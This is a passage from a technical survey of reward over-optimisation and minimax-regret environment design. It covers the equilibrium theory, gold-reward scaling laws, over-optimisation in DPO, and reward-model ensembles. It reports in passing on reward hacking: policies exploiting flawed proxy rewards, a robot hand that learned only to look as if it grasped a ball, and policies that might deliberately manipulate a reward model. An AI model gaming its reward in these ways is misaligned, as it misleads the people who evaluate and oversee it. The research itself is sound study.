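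By this definition, the "catastrophic Goodhart" of Kwa and colleagues need not be a catastrophe, because in their theorem the true reward stays close to that of the starting policy. If the starting policy is a harmless chatbot, the result is still a harmless chatbot, but one that scores higher on the learned reward.

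## What can be proved about training on high-regret environments

The theorems in the previous section concern a flawed reward in a fixed set of situations, whereas UED theory assumes the reward is correct and studies how to choose the situations. Its main result is that if the teacher picks the levels where the student's regret is highest, and training reaches an equilibrium, then no policy has a lower maximum regret than the student's.

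### The equilibrium argument

Dennis and colleagues treat training as a game in which the student chooses a policy π and the teacher chooses a probability distribution Λ over levels. Let G(π, Λ) be the student's average regret on levels drawn from Λ. The teacher's payoff is G and the student's is −G, so the game is zero-sum. An ordinary training algorithm that maximises the student's return also maximises −G, because the best achievable return on a level does not depend on what the student does, and so any increase in return lowers regret by the same amount.

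A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π*, Λ*) in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Compare π* with any other policy π′:

largest regret of π* = G(π*, Λ*) ≤ G(π′, Λ*) ≤ largest regret of π′

The equality holds because the teacher cannot improve on Λ*, so Λ* contains only levels where π* has its highest regret. G(π*, Λ*) is at most G(π′, Λ*) because the student cannot improve on π*. The average regret of π′ cannot exceed its largest regret. Since π′ could be any policy, π* is a minimax regret policy.

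Real training gets close to an equilibrium at best. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker guarantee for this case. If the student could lower its average regret by at most ε, and the teacher could raise it by at most δ, then the student's largest regret is within ε + δ of the minimum possible.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that, under three assumptions, a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. They assume that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap C between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of returns within either class, and that a single policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is below C on every level. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it does not minimize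 maximum regret.

Their example has five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. A cautious policy gets 75 on every level. Five specialists each get 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. Domain randomisation selects a specialist, which averages 80, even though it fails on one level in five. The cautious policy's largest regret is 25 and a specialist's is 100, so minimax regret selects the cautious policy.

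This result holds only if policies cannot randomise. A student that picks one of the five specialists at random each time averages 80 on every level, so its regret is 20 everywhere, which beats the cautious policy even though the student fails a fifth of the time. Ruling out randomisation matters because many games have no equilibrium without it. The problem disappears when success always earns 1 and failure 0, since a policy that always succeeds then has no regret.

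PAIRED uses the return of a second student, the antagonist, in place of the best achievable return. Its proof also needs the teacher and the antagonist to play their best *joint* response to the student. Suppose the teacher always builds a maze with a walled-in goal and both students always stand still. Neither student would gain by moving, because the goal is unreachable. The teacher would not gain by building another maze, because both students would stand still there too. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the student cannot solve anything. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

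### What the proof assumes

The argument uses exact regret, which a real teacher can usually only estimate. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes one common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, which is the highest return the student has achieved on a level minus the return its value function predicts.

If the regret estimate is wrong by at most e on every level, the teacher's choice is within 2e of the best one, so the student's largest regret rises by at most 2e. But this estimate, like those described earlier, is about 0 on a solvable maze that the student has never solved, where the true regret is about 1. The error e is then close to 1, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

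The guarantee also covers only the set of levels that the teacher can produce, and the student could behave in any way on levels outside it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a student that can see which level it is on has a largest regret within ε of the minimum if and only if its average return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels in the set. They use this to prove that minimax regret training protects against goal misgeneralisation within the set.

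Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on the unusual levels a regret-seeking teacher finds, and they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong there. With a learned reward, the student minimises its largest *proxy* regret. If the reward model is off by at most e on every answer, true regret exceeds proxy regret by at most 2e. But as the previous section explained, a reward model with a tiny average error can be badly wrong about rare answers.

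Finally, the guarantee assumes that the student trains only on levels the teacher chooses. Many systems mix in random levels, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) bound the effect of this in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. If a regret-maximising teacher supplies a share p of the levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, then at equilibrium the student's largest regret is within 2(1 − p) of the minimum. This bound is 0.2 with 10% random levels and 1 with 50%, at which point it guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway.

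Jiang and colleagues also construct a game in which the loss is nearly (1 − p)/2. Two of its many levels each have a policy that earns 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Mixing those two policies equally gives a largest regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. When half of the training levels are random, however, the student does slightly better by using policies that earn about 0.25 on the ordinary levels and about 0.5 on one of the two special ones, which raises its largest regret to almost 0.75. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend using random levels only to look for high regret and never updating the student on them. In theory, this gives a more robust policy even though the student trains on less data.

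### Stagnation on levels with irreducible regret

Even when regret is computed exactly and training reaches a perfect equilibrium, the student can perform much worse than it needs to. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1 and going the wrong way earns −1. The student can do no better than choose at random, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 on each maze.

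The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the goal is worth at most 0.9. Regret there cannot exceed 0.9, so the teacher always picks the T-mazes, each half of the time. The student has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes and never sees an ordinary maze. Even if it could not solve any ordinary maze, its largest regret would still be 1, the lowest possible, so minimax regret does not distinguish it from a student that solves them all.

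Abdel Sadek and colleagues split the student's average regret on any distribution of levels into two parts:

regret = (best average return of any one policy − student's average return) + irreducible regret

Training can reduce only the part in brackets. On an equal mix of the two T-mazes, every policy has an average return of 0, so that part is zero and the whole regret of 1 is irreducible.

Hidden information does not always cause this problem. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that irreducible regret is zero exactly when a single action is optimal in every state that the observations leave possible. For example, a student that does not know whether the goal is five or ten steps down a corridor should walk forward either way. An ambiguous prompt is more like the T-mazes. If half the people who write "make this shorter" want one sentence and the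 other half want a page, no single answer is best for both groups, and a teacher that maximises regret may keep choosing that prompt.

Beukman and colleagues solve this by playing a series of games. They first find an equilibrium of the ordinary game. For all later games, they fix the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher chose. They then remove those levels and play again on the rest, repeating the process until no levels remain. In the example, the first game fixes the student's random choice in the T-mazes. Ordinary mazes look different, so the student can still learn to solve them in later games.

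Each round provably keeps the student's largest regret as low as possible, leaves its regret on the removed levels unchanged, and never increases its largest regret on the remaining levels. The student might still miss the best result on a remaining level. For example, if an ordinary maze begins with a stretch that looks exactly like a T-maze, the student has to act there as it does in the T-maze.

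The full procedure could need as many games as there are levels, and each game has to reach equilibrium. It also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels. In practice, Beukman and colleagues stop after a few rounds, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that a single policy can often do well on all the levels. Another is that training on crude estimates of regret focuses less on levels with irreducible regret than training on exact regret does. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation worse.

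### False beliefs about hidden facts

A teacher changes how often the student meets each situation. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can teach the student false beliefs about things it cannot see.

Suppose a coin is behind one of two doors, and the student earns a reward of 1 for opening the door that hides it. In reality the coin is behind the left door 70% of the time. A student that has learned to open the left door has no regret when the coin is on the left and a regret of 1 when it is on the right. The teacher therefore favours levels with the coin on the right. Say these make up 60% of the curriculum.

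| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in reality | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Always right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Random door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The student learns to go right, which earns 0.3 in reality. The teacher will then favour cases where left is correct, and the two may go back and forth. Even an equilibrium would not fully solve the problem, because the minimax regret policy picks a door at random and earns 0.5 in reality, while always going left would earn 0.7. Minimax regret ignores how often each case occurs, which is useful when those frequencies are unknown but gives up reward when they are known.

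Oversampling is harmless if the student can find out the hidden fact before it has to act. If the doors were glass, the share of levels with the coin on the right would not affect the best policy. A small shift may also be harmless, since the student would still learn to go left with 55% of coins on the left. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, correctly choosing an apple earns 3 and correctly choosing a banana earns 10, so the apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%. If the true figure is 70%, a curriculum that raises it to 80% in training teaches the student to choose the apple when the banana is better.

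The simplest correction is to draw the hidden fact from its real distribution and let the teacher control everything else. This works for the coin, whose position affects only the final reward. It works less well for an agent learning to drive a car on roads with invisible ice, because if ice is rare in reality, it is also rare in training, and the agent gets little practice handling it.

Jiang and colleagues' SAMPLR lets the teacher choose icy roads but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step, it computes the real-world probability of each possible hidden fact, given what the student has observed so far. It draws a hidden fact from those probabilities, resets a simulator to match, and trains the student on the simulated reward and next state. The original level then continues as before.

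In the coin example, the system would redraw the coin's position each time the student reaches the doors. Going left would earn 0.7 on average, however many levels the teacher had built with the coin on the right. Now add a draught that points to the correct door 60% of the time. If it points right, the real probability that the coin is on the left is

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the system puts the coin on the left 61% of the time, and the student correctly learns to ignore the draught.

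Jiang and colleagues prove that a student within ε of optimal on the levels where its regret is highest, measured by the corrected rewards, is within ε of optimal on every level that can occur in reality. Training on levels at their real frequencies gives a weaker guarantee, because a student whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible could still lose a full point on a kind of road that makes up 1% of cases.

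SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any state, and it needs the real distribution of the hidden facts. The second requirement makes UED less appealing, because UED was meant for developers who cannot say how often each case occurs. For the ambiguous prompt above, rerunning a language model from the same text is easy, but the developer would have to know how many people want one sentence and how many want a page. The theory also assumes that the teacher never stops choosing a level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-maximising teacher can stop choosing such a level, as in the T-maze example.

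### Regret and learnability

Many tasks have only two outcomes, pass and fail. For these tasks, Rutherford and colleagues define a level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the student passes the level. If some policy always passes the level, the student's regret is 1 − p.

| Level | Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
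| Hard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures disagree most about solvable levels that the student never solves. Regret is highest there and learnability is zero.

Rutherford and colleagues explain the formula p(1 − p) as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. Another reason for the formula comes from a simple policy with one parameter, θ, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), so a small increase in θ raises the success rate most when p is 0.5. At p = 0.001, the slope is about 250 times smaller.

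Learnability is also much easier to measure than regret. It depends only on p, which can be estimated by running the student several times on a level. Measuring regret requires knowing whether the level is solvable, because 1 − p is highest on unsolvable levels, where regret is zero.

Switching to learnability loses the minimax guarantee. The teacher's payoff is now p(1 − p) and the student's is p, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the equilibrium argument fails. An equilibrium can even have the largest possible regret. Suppose every level is solvable, but the student always solves one trivial level and never solves any other. If the teacher proposes only the trivial level, the student already has a perfect score, and the teacher gains nothing by switching because learnability is zero on every level. This is an equilibrium, yet the student's largest regret is 1, while a policy that solves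 every level would have none. Real students rarely have a success rate of exactly zero on every level they have not mastered, so training may well escape this equilibrium, but no theorem guarantees it.

Learnability does not prevent stagnation either. If a fair coin toss during the attempt decides a level's outcome, the success rate p is 0.5 whatever the student does, so learnability stays at its maximum even though the student cannot improve.

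### Does training reach an equilibrium?

In the coin example, a student and teacher that always play their best response to each other never settle. The student goes left, the teacher moves the coin to the right, the student goes right, and so on. In the long run they choose each side about half the time, which matches the equilibrium, but at any moment the student is playing a bad strategy.

This is typical of zero-sum games. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) explains that the average strategy of standard learning algorithms converges to an equilibrium, while individual strategies may stay far from it. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour, so a developer who wanted the average strategy would have to save many versions of the policy and pick one at random for each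 attempt. Last-iterate convergence, in which the final strategies approach an equilibrium, is more useful, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that it usually takes considerably more work to prove. The 2026 paper proves it for games where the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, but return is not a linear function of a neural network's weights.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove what they describe as the first convergence guarantee for UED. Their teacher is a list of probabilities y, one for each of N fixed levels, instead of a neural network that builds levels. The student, with parameters x, and the teacher play

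min over x, max over y of Σ yᵢ · regretᵢ(x) + α · H(y)

where H(y) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. The entropy term gives the teacher a single best response that changes smoothly as the student learns. The teacher also has a much higher learning rate than the student, so it can keep up.

The teacher's best response is to choose level i with probability proportional to exp(regretᵢ/α), leaving aside a small minimum probability that the theorem requires for every level. A student that solved this game exactly would have a largest regret within α log N of the minimum, where N is the number of levels. For 4,000 levels and α = 0.01, α log N is about 0.08. A larger α loosens this bound but spreads training more widely, which also eases stagnation. If a T-maze has a regret of 1 and an ordinary maze has a regret of 0.9, the odds that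 the teacher chooses the T-maze over the ordinary maze are about 22,000 to 1 at α = 0.01 and 2.7 to 1 at α = 0.1.

The theorem guarantees only that at some point in training, the student reaches a policy where the slope of the worst-case objective is less than ε. Such a policy is nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to its parameters barely help, but it could be a local optimum with much higher regret than the best policy. For small ε, the bound on the number of training steps grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. The policy that satisfies the guarantee may not be the last one, and Monette and colleagues leave last-iterate convergence as an open problem.

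The proof assumes episodes of limited length, a policy that gives every action at least some minimum probability, and a score that makes the game zero-sum. Regret meets the zero-sum condition, but learnability does not. Monette and colleagues' practical algorithm also departs from the theory, for example by replacing low-scoring levels with new ones during training. The more recent *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the minimax result conditionally, saying that the student can solve every solvable level if it and the teacher reach a Nash equilibrium.

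## Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated human

The theorems about learned rewards show how optimisation can go wrong, but not how far a developer can optimise against a real reward model before the answers get worse. Measuring this requires true scores at many points during optimisation, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained summarising policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavier optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

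Mapping this curve for many reward models would take far more human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaces the human with a large reward model whose scores are defined as the truth.

### The gold-reward design

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the gold reward model. A policy wrote two answers to a prompt, and the answer that the gold model scored higher counted as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model, which they did not use in the optimisation itself.

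The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this difference in size imitates how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, but their averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

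### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in average gold score, measured in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a larger a makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger b makes the peak earlier and lower.

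For example, the gain for best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25 is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2 (4 nats) and returns to zero at d = 4 (16 nats). The usual expression for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n, converts these distances into numbers of samples.

| n | KL in nats | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
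| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the highest possible gain. Over-optimisation is slow in this example, and the policy still keeps two-thirds of the gain at n = 60,000.

The KL values in the table are upper bounds, but Beirami and colleagues prove that they exceed the true values by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 147, the error is below 0.005 nats if no answer has a probability above one in ten million.

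The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so its peak is much more sensitive to b than the best-of-n peak is. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the best-of-n peak from 1 nat to 4 nats, and the reinforcement learning peak from 7 nats to 403. A small error in the fitted b can put the predicted peak far from the true one. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to the starting policy.

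Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then used it to correctly predict the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They could not find a comparably good formula for the proxy scores.

If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mostly because the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length.

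An imperfect proxy can also produce other curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Reward model size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold *a* constant across proxy sizes, while *b* fell steadily as the number of parameters grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved results, but training for four passes over the same data did not.

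Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. So the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

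*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a different pattern with language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes on stories, while the proxy judges had 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before its verdict, policies with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters peaked around step 460, near the end of training, while a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

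These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence rather than by training step. A larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps. However, the larger policy in their experiments diverged less per step, so this may not explain the difference.

Raychev and colleagues also found that training with the more accurate judge often gives worse results. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but training with judges that gave only a verdict led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of this gap. Still, a developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set could pick the wrong one.

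Rewards based on written criteria can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on rubrics for medical questions reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. The gold score then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy, but not the gold score. It also made the policy settle closer to the starting policy, which a developer could achieve by stopping training early instead. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend on their training settings.

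This is compatible with the large benefit of a KL penalty in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, because a run with no penalty can continue far past its peak. Both a penalty and early stopping can prevent this, but to set either one well, a developer has to know roughly where the peak is. Researchers can use the gold model to find the peak in these experiments, but ordinary training has no gold model.

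### Reinforcement learning uses more KL than it needs

Reinforcement learning improved the gold score less than best-of-n did for the same KL divergence, and it over-optimised more slowly. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can change its wording in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score.

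Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how much KL the methods waste. They prove that the best policy under a penalty of strength β raises the average reward by exactly

β · [KL(q ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ q)]

where π₀ is the starting policy and q is the best policy. In the earlier example of the bland and the good answer, with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats, and the average reward rises by 0.70. If rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the gain is proportional to the square root of KL. For other distributions, the square root is only an approximation or an upper limit.

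Monteiro Paes and colleagues used samples from the starting policy to estimate the largest possible reward gain at each KL divergence, on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit at every KL divergence, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt) fell well short. Better training algorithms could therefore gain more reward at the same KL divergence. But if the reward is a flawed proxy, they could also start to over-optimise it at a smaller KL divergence.

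### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO leads to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each method and size they tried seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

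As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Where β allowed a large divergence, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to over-optimisation, showing little or none with 6.9 billion parameters.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

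DPO does not train a separate reward model, but its policy can still over-optimise. DPO treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward, so any mistake in this implicit reward is also a mistake in the policy. The comparisons leave many such mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives each a third of the time. The data contain two comparisons, one where a person preferred A to B and one where a person preferred B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B 49% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and gives C 98% of the time, even though nobody has judged C.

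In PPO, the KL penalty would discourage such a large shift to C, but DPO's loss has no separate term that does so. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions to see whether such a shift happens in practice. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data and made both compared sequences less likely.

Unlike in the gold-reward design, people supplied the training comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the fall in win rate could reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and the raters'. The early peaks are still a practical warning, because DPO's usual training statistics don't reveal them. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably predicted the win rate.

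### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The smaller term sets the limit. If K is small, a developer can gain by optimising harder. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation doesn't help, and only new comparisons can raise the limit.

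The proof simplifies language to a large pool of possible answers, whose rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy uses the results of M comparisons to choose an answer. These comparisons were chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt.

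One ceiling comes from the KL budget. For a normally distributed reward, a standard inequality says that a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every t > 0. This is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved an upper bound of this kind for rewards with sufficiently light tails.

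The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they reveal nothing about the rest. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of N independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A version of the same argument that allows N to vary gives

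gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

For example, if σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the data ceiling is 4.2. A KL budget of 4 nats limits the gain to 2.8, so the budget is the tighter constraint. Above 8.7 nats, the data become the tighter constraint.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these ceilings. They choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which ranks all the chosen answers with at most M comparisons. The policy then draws a random group of about exp(K) suitable answers and picks the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. Its gain grows as σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. If the comparisons contain random errors, ranking answers by how often they win gives the same growth rate, although it may need more data.

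The theorem predicts that true reward levels off rather than falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. The falls in experiments must therefore come from proxies that use their data less well than this ideal one, or from other departures from the simplified model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and used the gold model to judge 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with different values of n, and recorded the highest average gold gain for each proxy. They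 also reweighted the sampled answers by exp(reward/β), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all three proxy sizes with error-free labels, the square-root-log curve explained between 97.0% and 99.2%. Aouad and colleagues also tested the two smaller proxies with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones. With noisy labels, the square-root-log curve explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

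The experiment therefore clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M over this range, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The main reasons to prefer √(log M) are the theorem and the results for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, which it predicted significantly better than log M did.

The theorem also matches the experiment only loosely. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas the proxies had to score new answers to new prompts. The parameter p stands in for this generalisation, but Aouad and colleagues did not measure p. They did not train any policies either. Their peak gains show what a developer could achieve by using the gold model to choose the best n.

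If the law holds, collecting more comparisons has rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. The gain itself need not rise by 40%, because the fitted curve also includes the constant a, but a does not affect the ratio between successive improvements. Another factor of 500, to 150 million comparisons, would add only 77% as much gain as the first. If log M is the right curve instead, the second factor of 500 would add as much as the first, but it would still require 150 million comparisons.

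The theory also suggests how much the KL budget can grow with more comparisons. The two bounds imply that 500 times as many comparisons can support about 3 to 6 more nats. In best-of-n, this corresponds to multiplying n by between 22 and 500.

### What a simulated human cannot show

According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used simulated settings, because human evaluation is costly and too slow to track a training run. These studies measure the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not how well those labels reflect what people want.

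Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. In one case, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The gold-reward design uses the same score to produce the labels and evaluate the result, so a policy cannot fool the labeller and then fail the final evaluation.

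*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that people may split almost evenly between two answers because the difference in quality is small, or because it is large but takes effort to notice. For example, one of two programs may contain a serious security flaw that few raters would find. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. With a gold model, no difference is hidden in this way, because the model's score defines how good each answer is.

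A simulated human can also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) compares three sources of preferences for training and evaluating models: people, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). Yet using GPT-4's preferences produced no over-optimisation, while using preferences from people or the pool did. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 far above PPO, whereas people slightly preferred PPO. Matching the average human judgment is therefore not enough to reproduce how training on human preferences behaves.

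Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so easier to exploit. This cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with perfectly consistent labels. But the explanation does imply that the KL divergence at which a gold score peaks is a poor guide to where human ratings would peak.

The policies in these studies may also be too weak to show every kind of failure. Gao and colleagues did not expect theirs to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

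A gold model is also a learned reward model, and optimisation may produce answers that it misjudges. The one used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy on stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different language model compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. The gold model had favoured the stories from policies trained by verdict-only judges, but the other model preferred them in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

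## Remedies for over-optimisation tested with a simulated human

A KL penalty or early stopping limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes. Other remedies are meant to remove the mistakes or make them harder to exploit, and researchers can test them fairly cheaply with a gold reward model.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will get ordinary scores from the rest. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). The third method penalises answers on which the models disagree.

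Suppose five reward models score an odd answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them score a sound answer 1.5.

| Rule | Odd answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean shrinks the error but still ranks the odd answer first, while the two more cautious rules prefer the sound one.

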